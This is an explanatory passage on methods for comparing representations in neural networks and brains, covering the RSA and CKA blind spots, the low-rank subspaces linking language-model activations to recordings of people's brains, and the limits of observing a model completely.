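Researchers often compare a model with a brain, or two models with each other, by checking whether pairs of inputs that produce similar responses in one also do so in the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how much a population's responses to each pair of inputs differ, then correlates these differences across the two systems. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) makes a related comparison. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, show that both methods can miss large differences in what individual units do.

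They trained small image networks to recognise handwritten digits. In one version, an extra training objective pushed the units to specialise in particular digits. In the other, units responded to several digits in a graded way. Both versions were about 98.5% accurate. They then compared each version with the ordinary networks, over 20 training runs:

| Measure of similarity to ordinary networks | Ordinary | Specialised |
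|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Organisation of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The bottom row uses a measure that Bertram and colleagues propose. It places units close together if they respond to similar inputs, then compares the overall shape of the two arrangements. The networks also behaved slightly differently on heavily blurred digits, where the ordinary ones were 31.8% accurate and the specialised ones 28.2%.

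In recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex, a well-chosen 5% of the neurons gave almost the same similarity scores as the whole population. For RSA and CKA, even randomly chosen neurons worked well. A small sample can therefore be enough to compare overall responses, but we can infer little from a high score about what the other 95% are doing. However, a classifier that labelled inputs by their nearest neighbours sometimes did far worse when it used only a narrow group of similar neurons. In one dataset, its score fell from 0.80 to 0.20.

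CKA's insensitivity to rotation is a flaw only when the individual axes have their own roles. Two models that differ only by a rotation of the residual stream compute the same thing, and linear CKA, the usual form, correctly gives them a perfect score. Comparing individual coordinates could show a difference that has no bearing on behaviour. Neurons and MLP units do have their own roles, so ignoring how a representation is organised across them loses information.

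Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, has no standard equivalent of a neuron. They treated each combination of token and coordinate as a neuron and kept 2,000 of the roughly 150,000 candidates. The similarity scores were again insensitive to how the sampled units were organised, but Bertram and colleagues make no claim about what that organisation means in a transformer.

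### Predicting brain activity from a language model

Language models' activations can predict brain activity in people who hear the same words. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, asked how many dimensions of the activations are needed for this prediction. They used reduced-rank regression to predict brain recordings from the activations in three datasets of people listening to a podcast, a film or spoken stories. Two datasets came from electrodes inside the skull and one from brain scans.

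Between 1% and 3% of the model's dimensions predicted the recordings as well as all of them did. For the podcast, the average was 20 dimensions. PCA usually needed hundreds, because the directions with the most variance were not the most useful for prediction. The subspace also transferred to new people. Paris and Finn learned it from everyone except one person, then fitted a new mapping from the subspace to that person's recordings. It predicted that person's activity with tens of dimensions.

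A low count doesn't mean that brains and models share a small common code. One of the models was a version of GPT-2 with random weights, so a low count doesn't require anything learned in training. Paris and Finn suggest that the recordings may be too coarse to reveal more dimensions, or that the models may lack some of what the brain represents. The results also varied with the kind of recording. The two electrode datasets favoured similar linguistic features (a correlation of 0.70), but neither resembled the brain scans (−0.11 and −0.12).

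The subspace can also contain information that the model was never given. The volume of the speech was easier to decode from the brain-predictive dimensions than from the same number of principal components, although the model received only a transcript. Presumably some words tend to be louder than others, and the regression kept those linguistic differences because they help predict responses to sound. None of this shows that the language model uses these dimensions to choose its next word, because the regression selected them to predict brain activity.

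### What full observation settles

Humphries imagines recording every neuron in a brain indefinitely. He argues that even this wouldn't settle whether the brain works in few dimensions, because finding those dimensions isn't evidence that the brain uses them. Researchers can do something close to this thought experiment with language models, and the earlier experiments on models support his argument. Ma and Rui could see every activation at the line break of a couplet, but they had to swap activations to find out that most of their models didn't depend on the rhyme information there.

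Complete access to a model's activations removes some of the problems neuroscientists face. A neuron's activity may predict a choice only because an unrecorded cell drives both. A model's recorded activations contain every intermediate cause, so a researcher who finds that a probe direction has no effect can search them for the real cause. The researcher can also run the same prompt with and without an edit, whereas Katz and colleagues had to compare sessions and allow for changes in the animal.

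But even an exact edit can have effects beyond its target, because later layers respond to it. As the swapping experiments showed, much of a learned direction's effect can come from changes in where the model attends. Humphries describes the same kind of off-target effect in brains, although in a model researchers can trace it, for instance by freezing attention. Redundancy is also still a problem, since a complete record can reveal several copies of a property without showing which of them the model's behaviour depends on.

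Researchers can record every unit in a model, but searching over every layer, position and direction gives them far more chances to find a false pattern than searching over 90 electrodes, so held-out data matter even more.

The range of inputs also limits what researchers can conclude. Humphries warns that a simple task may use only a few of a neural population's dimensions, which makes the population look simpler than it is. A model's activations could look just as simple if researchers compare only prompts it refuses with prompts it answers. They can test a model on millions of varied prompts, which they can't do with a monkey, but they may not do so.
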